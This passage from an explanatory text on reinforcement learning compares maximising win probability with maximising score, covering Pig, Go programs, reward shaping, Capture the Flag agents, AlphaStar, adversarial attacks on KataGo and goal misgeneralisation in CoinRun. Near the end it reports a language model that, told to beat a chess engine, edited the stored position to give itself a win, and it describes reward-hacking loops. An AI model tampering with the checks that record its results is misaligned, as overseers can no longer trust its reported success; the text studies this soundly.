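In Slay the Spire 2, the player builds a deck and fights through a series of floors, with a boss at the end of each act. According to the game's developer, people win 16% of games at the lowest difficulty. Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticSTS*, tested language-model agents at that difficulty and recorded both wins and a score of their own design. A win scores 100, and a loss scores the number of the floor where the agent died plus about 17 points for each boss it had beaten.

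Five versions of an agent based on Gemini 3.1 Pro each played ten games. The last column below gives the average score of the lost games, calculated from the other two columns.

| Version of the agent | Wins | Average score | Average score when it lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 3 of 10 | 70.4 | 58 |
| Fuller prompt | 4 of 10 | 69.6 | 49 |
| With hand-written strategy guides | 6 of 10 | 85.5 | 64 |
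| With guides filled in from templates | 6 of 10 | 83.3 | 58 |
| With hand-written guides and notes on past games | 6 of 10 | 82.1 | 55 |

The three versions that won most also scored highest, by more than ten points. Much of this agreement comes from the scoring rule, which gives every win the same score and every loss less. In the only reversal, the fuller prompt won one more game than the basic prompt but scored slightly less, because it made less progress in the games it lost. With ten games per version, even the difference between three wins and six could be due to chance.

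When an agent never wins, its score measures only how far it gets before it loses. Cheng and colleagues gave the guides and notes to two other models and played five games with each. Neither model won a game with or without the guides and notes, but Qwen 3.6-27B's average score rose by 84.5% with them, from 14.6 to 26.9, and DeepSeek V4-Pro's fell by 18.1%, from 41.3 to 33.8.

Nobody trained an agent to maximise this score. If someone did, the agent could still learn to avoid risks it needs to take to win. For example, an agent that never won, but always beat two bosses and then died on floor 48, would score about 83 every time, while one that won 70% of its games and died on floor 10 in the rest would average 73.

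## Winning by more or winning more often

In Go, Pong and basketball, whoever has more points at the end wins. Even so, an agent that maximises its average margin can win fewer games than one with a smaller average margin, because the average also depends on how large each win or loss is.

### A step at zero

Let M be the final margin, the agent's points minus its opponent's. The expected margin is E[M], and the win probability is

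P(M > 0) = E[1(M > 0)]

1(M > 0) is a step function of M, equal to 0 for every defeat and 1 for every win. Two extra points raise it from 0 to 1 if they turn a one-point defeat into a one-point win, but leave it unchanged if they turn a 30-point win into a 32-point one.

In a game without chance, the two objectives do not conflict for perfect players. From any position, the player to move can guarantee some largest margin whatever the opponent does, and can guarantee a win exactly when that margin is positive. A player who maximises the guaranteed margin therefore also gets the best guaranteed result. But a player who wants only to win may win by one point when a 30-point win was available.

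Once the game involves dice, or players who make mistakes, a move leads to a range of possible margins. Suppose the margins after each move follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

P(M > 0) = Φ(μ/σ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations above its mean. The table compares a safe move with a bold one, for a player who is ahead and for one who is behind.

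| Situation | Move | Average margin | Standard deviation | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead | Safe | +2 | 1 | 98% |
| Ahead | Bold | +5 | 10 | 69% |
| Behind | Safe | −2 | 1 | 2% |
| Behind | Bold | −5 | 10 | 31% |

An agent that maximises expected margin plays the bold move when it is ahead and the safe move when it is behind, and both choices make it less likely to win.

The chance of winning depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A larger σ brings the ratio closer to zero and the chance of winning closer to 50%, which lowers the chance when μ is positive and raises it when μ is negative. A player who is ahead should therefore avoid variance, and a player who is behind should seek it. With a standard deviation of 10, the bold move would have to average +20 to match the safe one for the leader. For the player who is behind, it is the better choice as long as it averages more than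 −20.

The mean and standard deviation may not be enough to rank two policies when margins do not follow a bell curve. In a coin game in the mathematics magazine Chalkdust, each head adds a point, each tail takes one away, and the player chooses how many coins to flip. Every flip is worth 0 points on average, so every policy has the same expected score. The best policy for winning stops flipping at a score of 6 or more and gambles heavily when behind, so it tends to produce either a narrow win or a bad defeat.

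The effect is easy to calculate in a simpler version, where a player may flip up to 100 coins and wins by finishing above 0. Flipping all 100 wins 46% of the time. Flipping one at a time and stopping as soon as the score reaches 1 wins 92% of the time, and the player finishes the other games about 12 points below 0 on average. Training an agent on expected score would not favour either policy.

Looking only at won games makes bold moves seem better than they are. In the table, a leader who wins does so by about 10 points on average with the bold move and by 2 with the safe move. *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021) reports a similar pattern in video games for Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses moves by exploring many possible continuations. MixMax, a version biased towards high scores, ranked above the ordinary method on won games alone, but it often died and did significantly worse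 overall.

### Pig, an exactly solved case

Pig is a two-player dice game in which the first to reach 100 points wins. On each turn, a player rolls a die as often as they like and adds up the results. They can hold to add this turn total to their score, but if they roll a 1 first, they lose it and the turn passes to the opponent.

With a turn total of k, one more roll adds 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 points with a probability of 1/6 each, and loses k points with a probability of 1/6. The average change is

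(2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)/6 − k/6 = (20 − k)/6

This is positive below 20 and negative above it, so "hold at 20" maximises the expected points per turn.

Todd Neller and Clifton Presser worked out how to maximise the chance of winning instead, in *Optimal Play of the Dice Game Pig* (2004). Write P(i, j, k) for the chance that the player to move wins with i points banked, an opponent on j and a turn total of k. The two choices are worth

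hold: 1 − P(j, i + k, 0)

roll: [1 − P(j, i, 0)]/6 + [P(i, j, k + 2) + … + P(i, j, k + 6)]/6

and P(i, j, k) is the larger of the two. The chances depend on one another in a loop, because both players can roll a 1 and return to the same scores. Neller's program used value iteration, which starts from a guess and recalculates every chance until the numbers settle. In reinforcement-learning terms, the only reward is 1 for a win and γ is 1.

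Science News' *Playing Pig, Optimally* describes a position where the two policies can lead to different choices. The opponent has 99 points, and the player has banked 78 and built up a turn total of 20. Another roll would leave the expected turn total unchanged, so a player maximising expected points could roll or hold. But rolling wins at once with a probability of 5/6, or 83%. If the player holds at 98, the opponent wins immediately unless they roll a 1, and the player's chance of winning is 1/7, or 14%.

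Such positions are not common enough to make "hold at 20" a terrible policy. If both players play optimally, the one who starts wins 53% of the time. An optimal player who starts against "hold at 20" wins 58.7% of the time, and "hold at 20" wins 47.8% when it starts. Averaged over who goes first, "hold at 20" wins about 45% of its games against the optimal policy, so maximising points per turn lowers its win rate by about five percentage points. "Hold at 20" is close to optimal when both scores are low. When either score is high, it is better to try to win on the current turn.

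The same holds with two dice, where a single 1 loses the turn total and a double 1 loses the player's whole score. *Deriving the Optimal Strategy for the Two Dice Pig Game* (2022) found that the best fixed threshold, "hold at 23", won 47.5% of the time against the optimal policy. The optimal player takes more risks as the opponent approaches 100, especially when their own score is low. Against an opponent on 90, they try to reach 100 in one turn.

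### A Go program trained on points

Go is a game without dice in which two players place stones on a board to surround territory. Each player scores the area they control, the second player adds a fixed compensation called *komi*, usually 7.5 points on a full-sized board, and the higher score wins. Go programmers have long believed that training a program to maximise its margin does not work, although the argument for perfect players implies that it should also produce winning play.

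Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues tested this belief in *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022). They trained a copy of Leela Zero, an open-source program that learns Go by playing itself, on a 9×9 board, with the final score difference as its target instead of the usual win or loss. They called this version Leela Zero Score and compared it with SAI, a related program trained on the same board by the same process, but with wins and losses as its target.

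Leela Zero Score learned to play sensibly, but it stayed well below SAI throughout training. After the first 200,000 practice games, the gap was roughly constant at about 1,500 points on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten expected wins for each loss. If the Elo formula holds over a gap this wide, Leela Zero Score would beat SAI about once in 5,600 games. The researchers estimated the gap from 207 matches of 20 games each against SAI networks of many different strengths. Enlarging Leela Zero Score's network a final time, after 900,000 games, brought no real improvement over the next 400,000.

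The program also lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur who studied its style. It could not give up points to make a win safer, and in balanced positions it pressed for more points until it lost. The step function predicts this behaviour, because a small lead in Go can be safe. A move with an expected lead of half a point and a standard deviation of half a point wins 84% of the time. An agent that maximises points would instead choose a move with an expected lead of one point and a standard deviation of 5, which wins only 58% of the time.

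Maximising points may not fully explain the program's weakness. A network that predicts margins has to learn a much wider range of results than one that predicts wins, and a few lopsided games can add a lot of noise, so it may judge positions less accurately. The program's search also balances each move's estimated value against a bonus for rarely examined moves, and changing the units from wins to points can upset this balance. The comparison rests on one training run of Leela Zero Score. A cleaner test would train a single network to predict the probability of each final margin, then use it to choose moves by average margin in some games and by win probability in others.

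Some evidence suggests that scores are not too noisy to learn from. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, whose network predicts the winner, the final margin and the owner of each point on the board. A training run without the margin and ownership predictions took about 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. Wu's explanation is that a win or loss alone does not show which part of the board decided the game, while the detailed result shows where the network misjudged. KataGo still chose its moves mainly to win, so score can be useful information for an agent even where it makes a poor objective. The test does not rule out a noise problem in Leela Zero Score, though, because there the margin replaced the win-or-loss result instead of supplementing it.

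In a 2023 revision of their paper, Pasqualini and colleagues offer a theory of why a game without chance should behave like one with it. They show that in games of chance, a policy that maximises wins chooses a higher variance in score when it is losing. They propose that in Go, an agent's imperfect judgement has the same effect as chance. The agent cannot calculate the game to the end, so the more uncertain a position is, the more the final margin can vary. They checked this with a human expert and an AlphaZero-like program, which is weaker evidence than a match between agents with the two objectives would be. If the theory is right, the gap between the objectives should narrow as play approaches perfection, because fewer errors would remain to cause variance.

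### Points thrown away

An agent trained only on winning has the opposite fault of wasting points when it is far ahead. Suppose its expected final margin is 14.5 points, with a standard deviation of 3. Wasting a point lowers its chance of winning by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, which is far too little for a neural network to detect. So programs of the AlphaGo type give away points near the end of games they are winning, and AlphaGo's "slack" move against Lee Sedol may have been an example.

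*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) tested networks on five endgame positions with more than one winning move. In one, White was 5 points behind on the board but had a komi of 9.5, so was winning by 4.5. Many of the networks had a familiar-looking cut among their candidate moves, which would have lost White a point but still won the game.

A leader who gives up three points to settle a dangerous fight makes the win safer, as the safe move in the table does. The endgame moves in question give up points without making the win any safer. They confuse people who use the program to study the game, and a series of them can lose the lead, as Schmidt, Moran and colleagues note in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2020). The step is just as flat when the agent is far behind, so every move looks equally hopeless and the agent has no reason to stay close enough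 to profit from a mistake.

### Adding a slope to the step

KataGo's remedy is to keep the step and add a gentle slope. For a final margin x, Wu defines the utility that the search maximises as

u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

Here sign(x) is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, b is the width of the board, and c sets how much points count. Wu began with c = 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training. Before each search, the program sets x₀ to its current estimate of the margin. The curve is steepest at x₀, so a point counts about as much when the program is 50 points ahead as when the game is level.

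The formula gives an exact price for points. A win is worth 2 more than a loss, so each percentage point of win probability is worth 0.02. On a full 19×19 board with c = 0.4, the slope has these effects:

| Gain over the expected margin | Added utility | Equivalent in win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.013 | 0.7 percentage points |
| 10 points | 0.12 | 6 percentage points |
| No limit | 0.40 | 20 percentage points |

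In the example with a leader, the bold move gains three points on average, which is worth at most 0.04. It also lowers the chance of winning from 98% to 69%, a loss of 0.57, so KataGo would play safe. In the endgame, when two moves both win but one wastes a point, a difference of 0.013 is enough to decide between them.

Because the curve flattens, the program favours likely gains over large, unlikely ones. A guaranteed gain of 2 points adds 0.027, while a one-in-ten chance of 20 points adds 0.021, although both average 2 points.

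Wu introduced the score utility to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games, in which one side starts with an advantage. Every training run in the paper includes it, so the results do not show whether KataGo would have won more without it. KataGo still became very strong, so a modest reward for points is evidently compatible with winning. In three matches of 400 games against ELF OpenGo, Facebook's version of AlphaZero for Go, KataGo won 239, 246 and 254 games, after training with about a fiftieth of the computation.

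When SAI is ahead, it can instead move the step by adding hypothetical bonus points to the opponent's score and choosing the move most likely to win even so. In the example of the 14.5-point lead, a bonus of 12 leaves the program 2.5 points ahead on the adjusted score, with an 80% chance of winning. Wasting a point would lower that to 69%, a difference large enough for a network to detect easily. But the bonus must not be too large. With a bonus of 20, the program would be 5.5 points behind on the adjusted score and would start taking the risks appropriate to a losing player, even though its real lead was already enough to win.

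The parameter λ controls how far SAI goes in this direction. In two of the five endgame positions, the networks already chose the best move more than 90% of the time at λ = 0, so raising λ made no difference. In the other three, a higher λ made them choose the best move more often. These positions show that the method recovers wasted points, but not how many more games it loses as a result.

Any such method needs win probabilities for many different bonuses. One earlier approach used a network to estimate 41 of them at once, for bonuses from −20 to 20 points. Morandin, Amato and colleagues, the developers of SAI, considered this unreliable because each practice game had to supply training data for all 41 estimates.

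### Rewards from rank

Somebody has to choose the values of KataGo's c and SAI's λ. Schmidt and colleagues wanted to avoid such a choice, so their method needs only a ranking of outcomes, for example with all wins above all losses and bigger wins above smaller ones. The program keeps a record of recent games between versions of itself. If a new outcome beats a fraction f of those in the record, the reward is f, or 2f − 1 on a scale from −1 to 1. The rewards therefore adjust as the program improves and big wins become rarer.

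The changing rewards create a difficulty, since a value the network learned last week may be out of date. Schmidt and colleagues therefore have the network predict the outcome itself, and the program converts it into a reward using the latest record. If the network expects a win in 11 moves with probability 0.60, a loss in 14 with probability 0.35 and a draw with probability 0.05, the value of the position is

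0.60 · F(win in 11) + 0.35 · F(loss in 14) + 0.05 · F(draw)

where F is the current reward for each outcome.

They tried the method on a game with two chess kings on a board 3 squares wide and 9 long. A player wins by capturing the other king or reaching the far end. They judged wins by speed rather than points. After each round of training, the agents played 18 games against a perfect opponent. Agents trained on plain wins and losses had trouble reaching perfect play, and some held winning positions but made pointless moves until the game timed out as a draw. Agents with a hand-made reward for speed learned fastest. The agent with rank-based rewards started slowly because it had no past results to compare with, but it also learned to play optimally.

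This game contains no chance, and Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that in theory any reward that rises with the ranking would lead to optimal play in it. In a game with chance or persistent errors, the ranking alone does not determine how much risk to take for a bigger win, so the record of past games determines this by default. Suppose half the games in the record are wins. On the scale from 0 to 1, the narrowest win and the narrowest loss both earn about 0.5, because they are adjacent in the ranking. An agent choosing between a certain narrow win and a gamble with a 60% chance of a record win and a 40% chance of a crushing defeat would take the gamble, since its expected reward is 0.6 rather than 0.5, and would lose 40% of games it could have won.

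Schmidt and colleagues also offer a version that restores part of the step. It treats each pair of recorded games as a two-game match. A player who wins both games gets a full point, but one who is ahead only on the tiebreak, such as the size or speed of a win, gets α points, with α below 1. At α = 0.5, the agent in the example would give up the narrow win only for a better than 67% chance of the record win. As α approaches 0, it would need near certainty. This restores control over the trade-off between winning and winning well, but somebody has to choose α. In the kings game, the agent with α = 0.5 learned faster at first but then got stuck for some time on a suboptimal way of playing.

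### Optimising the whole distribution

All these methods give each final result a number and maximise the average of that number. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) study a wider class of objectives in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. Their agent learns the whole distribution of possible returns, and the engineer chooses which feature of it to maximise. This could be the probability of a positive margin, the average of a curve such as KataGo's, or the average over only the worst cases, which a cautious engineer might prefer.

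An objective with a step at zero requires the agent to take the current score into account. An agent that maximises expected points can ignore the score, because the points it already has add the same amount to every option. Suppose a safe final move adds 2 points with a standard deviation of 1, and a bold one adds 5 with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores are level, the safe move wins 98% of the time and the bold one 69%. If the agent is 6 points behind, the safe move almost never wins and the bold one wins 46% of the time. An agent that could not see the score would have to make the same choice in both situations.

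Ávila Pires and colleagues therefore add a running total, the *stock*, to the state. If c is the stock and r the reward at the next step, then

new stock = (c + r)/γ

With γ = 1, the stock is the points so far plus a starting value that the engineer sets. With a lower γ, the division keeps past rewards in the same units as the discounted rewards still to come. The stock plus the future return always equals the original total multiplied by a positive number, so its sign stays the same at every step. An agent can therefore maximise the chance of a positive total at each move without contradicting its earlier plans.

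The researchers extended DQN to build an agent on these principles, which they called DηN. In Pong, they showed that a single trained agent could aim for various final scores, which they specified through the starting stock. This is good evidence that an agent can control its final score. It does not establish that an agent trained on the step would win more games than one trained on average margin, because the Pong agent was aiming at particular scores.

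Discounting can also make an agent that maximises its probability of a positive margin treat a loss as a win. With γ = 0.99, an agent that gains one point immediately and concedes two points 100 steps later has a discounted margin of 1 − 2 × 0.37, or about +0.27, although it has lost by a point. With γ = 1, the margin is −1 and the game counts as a loss.

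## Rewarding only the win: what it fixes and what it leaves

If the aim is to win, the obvious remedy is to reward only winning. With a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for any other result and γ = 1, an agent's expected return is its win probability, so in the maze it would choose the cautious policy A. The agent may still delay the win in a won position, as the chess and Hex programs did, but it gains nothing by rushing, circling or collecting coins.

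In games with draws, the engineer also has to decide what a draw is worth. Suppose a solid policy wins 40% of its games and draws the rest, while a bold one wins half and loses half. If the reward is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, the bold policy has the higher expected reward, 0.50 to 0.40. If a loss earns −1 instead, the expected reward is P(win) − P(loss), and the solid policy is ahead, 0.40 to 0. The second reward suits a chess tournament where a draw earns half a point, while the first suits a player who must win the last game to take the title.

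### Too few wins to learn from

The drawback is that an untrained agent may almost never win. Suppose reaching the exit of a maze takes ten correct turns, each chosen from three options. An agent that turns at random and cannot backtrack wins about one game in 59,000. All its other games return 0, so their returns do not distinguish better decisions from worse ones. Giving −1 for a loss does not help, because all those games then return −1.

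The problem is milder in Go, where even a game between two random players always has a winner. But that single result is still the only feedback on every move of the game. If one opening move wins 51% of games and another wins 50%, it takes about 20,000 games with each to reduce the margin of error on the difference to one percentage point.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Engineers often add shaping rewards for progress, as OpenAI did for Dota 2. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of shaping that never changes which policy is best. The engineer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which should be higher in more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

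γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a game of T moves, the discounted sum of these bonuses is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, and with the same power of γ. They all cancel, which leaves γ^T·Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), the result that *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives. If the potential is 0 wherever a game can end, then

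shaped return = original return − Φ(s₀)

The policy does not affect the starting state, so the bonuses shift every policy's expected return by the same amount and do not change the ranking of policies.

Suppose the maze agent is three moves from the exit and γ is 1. The potentials are 0.2 at the start, 0.5 in the corridor, 0.8 in the doorway and 0 once the game is over.

| Move | Reward for winning | Bonus | Total |
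|---|---|---|---|
| Start to corridor | 0 | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Corridor to doorway | 0 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Doorway to exit | 1 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Whole game | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

If the guard catches the agent in the doorway instead, the bonuses are the same and the game returns −0.2. A win is still worth exactly 1 more than a loss, but the agent now gets feedback from its first move. If it walks back from the corridor to the start, it loses the 0.3 it gained, so pacing back and forth earns nothing.

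Klassen (2016) points out in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, that the best possible potential is the value of each state under the best policy. With a win reward, this value is the probability of winning from that state with best play. A mistake that cuts the probability from 80% to 50% then brings an immediate penalty of 0.3. An engineer who knew these probabilities would hardly need to train an agent, so in practice the potential is a rough guess. In one experiment by Ng and colleagues, a robot crossed a grid with a penalty of 1 per step, and its moves went as intended about 80% of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, or −10 for a square eight steps away.

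Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged for any rewards and any γ, including badly chosen ones. If an agent has a terminal reward and γ = 0.99, shaping will help it learn to rush, because rushing is still the best policy for that objective. A poor potential can also slow learning.

### Bonuses that change the goal

Klassen's slides show how an ordinary bonus for progress can fail. A bicycle has to travel along a short row of positions. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. The designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction to speed up learning. A step forward and a step back now give a total of 2 − 1 = 1, so without a discount the agent can collect more reward by going back and forth forever than by finishing. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential with values 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the row, a step back loses the 3 that the step forward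 gained, and the round trip again totals −2.

This happened in a 1998 experiment that Klassen quotes. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. The agent steering the boat in CoastRunners learned the same kind of loop 18 years later.

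Paying each bonus only once prevents endless loops, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus can still change which policy is best. Suppose the maze agent earns 0.5 the first time it reaches the doorway and 1 for winning. A policy that always reaches the doorway but wins only 50% of its games earns 1.0 on average. A policy that reaches the doorway in 60% of its games and wins all of those earns 0.9, although it wins more often.

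Even potential-based bonuses can favour the wrong policy if the potential is not 0 at the end of the game. Suppose the final state keeps the potential of the place where the guard catches the agent. A policy that always runs to the doorway and gets caught there returns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Another policy wins 70% of its games, returning 0.8 each time, and gets caught at the start in the rest, returning 0. Its average is 0.56, so the agent would choose the policy that never wins. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) warns that this mistake is easy to make because engineers commonly cut training into episodes that can stop in any state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the remedy is to subtract, on the last move, the potential that the previous move added.

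The formula also needs the γ, because without it each bonus would be Φ(s′) − Φ(s). At γ = 0.99, a trip from the start to the corridor and back would then earn 0.3 − 0.99 × 0.3, or 0.003, because the negative bonus comes one step after the positive one and is discounted more. Repeating the trip forever would be worth about 0.15, while a quick loss would be worth about −0.2. An agent that was unlikely to win would have a reason to keep repeating the trip.

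Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus that is not potential-based can make a worse policy look best in some environment, so an engineer who uses one has to know something about the game to be sure that it is safe. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) extends the guarantee to games with several players, where potential-based shaping leaves the *Nash equilibria* unchanged. These are the combinations of policies in which no player can gain by being the only one to switch.

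Newer systems often do not meet these conditions. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), a review of twelve families of methods, notes that the classical guarantee assumes a fixed potential, while many current methods revise their bonuses as the agent learns. Some researchers now have language models write the shaping rewards. The rewards in *When LLM Reward Design Fails* include penalties for stagnating and omit the discount correction, and the paper acknowledges that they carry no guarantee.

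### Capture the Flag: letting wins choose the rewards

Another approach is to start with bonuses that may be wrong and correct them by checking which ones lead to wins. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams score captures by taking the flag from each other's base and carrying it home, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to their own base. Each agent makes 15 decisions a second, or 4,500 per game.

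An agent rewarded only for the result, with 1, 0 or −1, learned nothing. Heavy discounting may explain this failure, which makes it weaker evidence against win rewards. The researchers list a γ of 0.99 for their training, which gives an effective horizon of less than seven seconds. If this agent used the same γ, as their description suggests, a win had a weight of about 1% half a minute before the end and almost none before that. OpenAI Five's small run with a reward only for the result did learn, with a one-hour horizon.

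A second agent used Quake's own points as its reward. A player gets 6 points for capturing a flag, 5 when a teammate captures one, 2 for tagging an opponent who is carrying the flag, and 1 for each of several smaller feats. This agent improved but levelled off below strong human players. One flaw in this reward is that a player loses no points when the other team captures a flag.

The researchers' main agent, FTW (short for "For the Win"), had its own reward for each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged. The researchers decided only which events were good and which were bad, and the sizes started out random. Thirty agents then trained in parallel, in games against one another. From time to time, the program compared pairs of agents, and one that was losing too often to the other copied its network, rewards and settings. It then changed some of the copied values at random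 by 20%. There were therefore two objectives:

within an agent: maximise E[discounted sum of its own rewards]

between agents: maximise P(the agent's team wins)

The first still had a horizon of seven seconds. But rewards that helped agents win spread through the population, and others died out. Early in training, the agents' rewards for picking up the enemy flag were large. Later these shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture doubled.

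The researchers trained one population of agents on Quake's points and another on evolved rewards, with everything else the same. In a test with no opponents, pairs trained on Quake's points captured an average of 14 flags per game, and pairs trained on evolved rewards captured 23. Adding a memory that worked at two speeds raised the second figure to 37. The test measured teamwork and navigation, not winning, but the full FTW agent also won more often than strong human players. Teams of two people captured an average of 16 fewer flags per game than teams of two agents.

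This method needs a population of agents and a great many games, about 450,000 in FTW's training. A set of rewards could be judged only by its results against the agents in the population at the time.

### AlphaStar: learning from people first

DeepMind kept the result as the main reward for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar and made wins common from the start. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) reports a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, with no discount. Agents with the same outcome rewards had failed to win any games in the StarCraft experiments of 2017. AlphaStar, however, began by imitating 971,000 recorded games between people from the top 22% of players. Imitation alone placed it above 84% of human players.

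Human games continued to guide it during reinforcement learning. In some games, the agent received the opening plan of a human player, chosen at random, and extra rewards for building the same things in the same order. It also paid a penalty whenever its choices drifted from those of the version that had only imitated people. The researchers tested these parts in a smaller experiment with one map and one race:

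| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human games | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
| The same, with the penalty for drifting | 1,400 |
| The same, with human plans as well | 1,540 |

On this scale, a player that never acts rates 0, the game's very easy built-in opponent rates 418 and its elite one rates 603. Without human games, the agent ended up weaker than the very easy opponent. Even when the agent started from human play, reinforcement learning added only 84 points unless the researchers also kept it close to human play.

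Their explanation is that an agent exploring on its own forgets or never discovers whole strategies. An agent that has learned to fight on the ground will do worse at first if it tries aircraft, because using them well takes thousands of coordinated actions. The penalty and the plans keep the agent trying such strategies long enough to find out whether they win.

These additions are not potential-based, and they can conflict with winning. They penalise an agent for choosing a move that no human would play, even when that move is better. Vinyals and colleagues limited the conflict by applying each type of plan reward only a quarter of the time, and by also training the agent without a plan, which is how it played in its public matches.

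Language model training in 2025 and 2026 follows a similar order. The model first learns from a huge amount of human text, then often from a single undiscounted reward for a correct final answer. By then it already answers some questions correctly, so it earns the reward often enough to learn from it.

### Winning against whom?

Even if training succeeds, the agent maximises its win probability only against the opponents it trained with. Suppose 90% of them play style X and 10% play style Y. One policy beats X 95% of the time and always loses to Y, so it wins 85.5% of its games. A second policy beats both styles 80% of the time. The win reward favours the first policy, but an opponent who noticed its weakness would switch to Y and win every game.

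In self-play, an agent trains against its current self and can cycle through strategies, learning strategy A to beat B, then C to beat A, then B again to beat C. In the AlphaStar experiments, agents trained this way had a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 of agents that also played past versions. But their win rate against the past version they found hardest to beat averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the agents that also played past versions.

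DeepMind's solution was to have AlphaStar's main agents play more often against the past players that beat them most. In the simplest version of the rule, an opponent's share of the games is proportional to the agent's chance of losing to it. An agent that beats one player 95% of the time and never beats another would play the second in about 95% of its games. This shifts the objective from the average win rate towards the win rate against the hardest opponent.

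The researchers also trained *exploiters*, agents meant only to find weaknesses in the others. Adding them raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824. The researchers then looked across the whole league of past and current players for rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. They counted about three million that included at least one exploiter, and only about 200 that involved main agents alone.

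AlphaStar earned its Grandmaster rating on anonymous accounts, against people who did not know they were playing it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that this does not measure how well it would do against someone who played it repeatedly. Jaderberg and colleagues tested this with FTW by having two professional games testers play a pair of agents on one fixed, complicated map. After six hours of practice, the testers won consistently by learning the routes the agents usually took and avoiding them. When the map changed every game, as it had in the agents' training, the testers won only 25% of the time.

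Starting in 2022, researchers trained programs solely to beat KataGo, a Go program that was by then far stronger than any human. These attackers won most of their games against it, even though human amateurs could beat them. KataGo's training had given it a very high win rate against opponents like itself, but the attackers played very differently. Later defences, such as training KataGo on the positions the attackers had used, stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers could still beat it.

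### A coin at the end of the level

An agent can also fail without an opponent, because it has learned a different goal that happened to coincide with winning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin ends the level and earns a reward of 10. Nothing else earns a reward, so the agent is rewarded only for winning.

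In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million steps and learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. The reward was correct, but "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same in every training level, so training on those levels could not have favoured one over the other. The CoastRunners boat collected a high reward for bad racing, but the CoinRun agent's reward falls when it pursues the wrong goal, so a test on levels where the two goals differ would reveal the fault.

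The agents did not ignore the coin entirely. An agent that could not see it would still sometimes run into it on the way. The researchers calculated how often such an agent would miss the coin, and the trained agents missed it somewhat less often.

Further tests showed that the agent had not learned a single consistent goal. Its value function gave high values to the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference across 950 images. The value was highest just before the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases where it got that far. Its policy was to move right, even when that took it away from the position with the highest value.

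A more varied set of levels largely solves the problem in this game. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) reports success with an agent that kept learning on the new levels without receiving rewards there. The first two remedies take little work, but an engineer has to suspect that the coin's position matters before varying it.

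In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent opens chests with keys and is rewarded only for opening chests. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A StarCraft agent rewarded only for winning could learn to hoard minerals in the same way if the richer side nearly always won in training.

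### Wins the rules do not allow

Equating return with win probability also assumes that the program recording the result cannot be fooled. In early 2025, Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's language model o1-preview, when told to beat a strong chess engine, sometimes edited the file that stored the position to give itself a winning one. The model had not trained on this task, but a reward for winning would have reinforced the trick, because the program would have recorded a win.

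## Reward clipping and PopArt: counting rewards or adding them up

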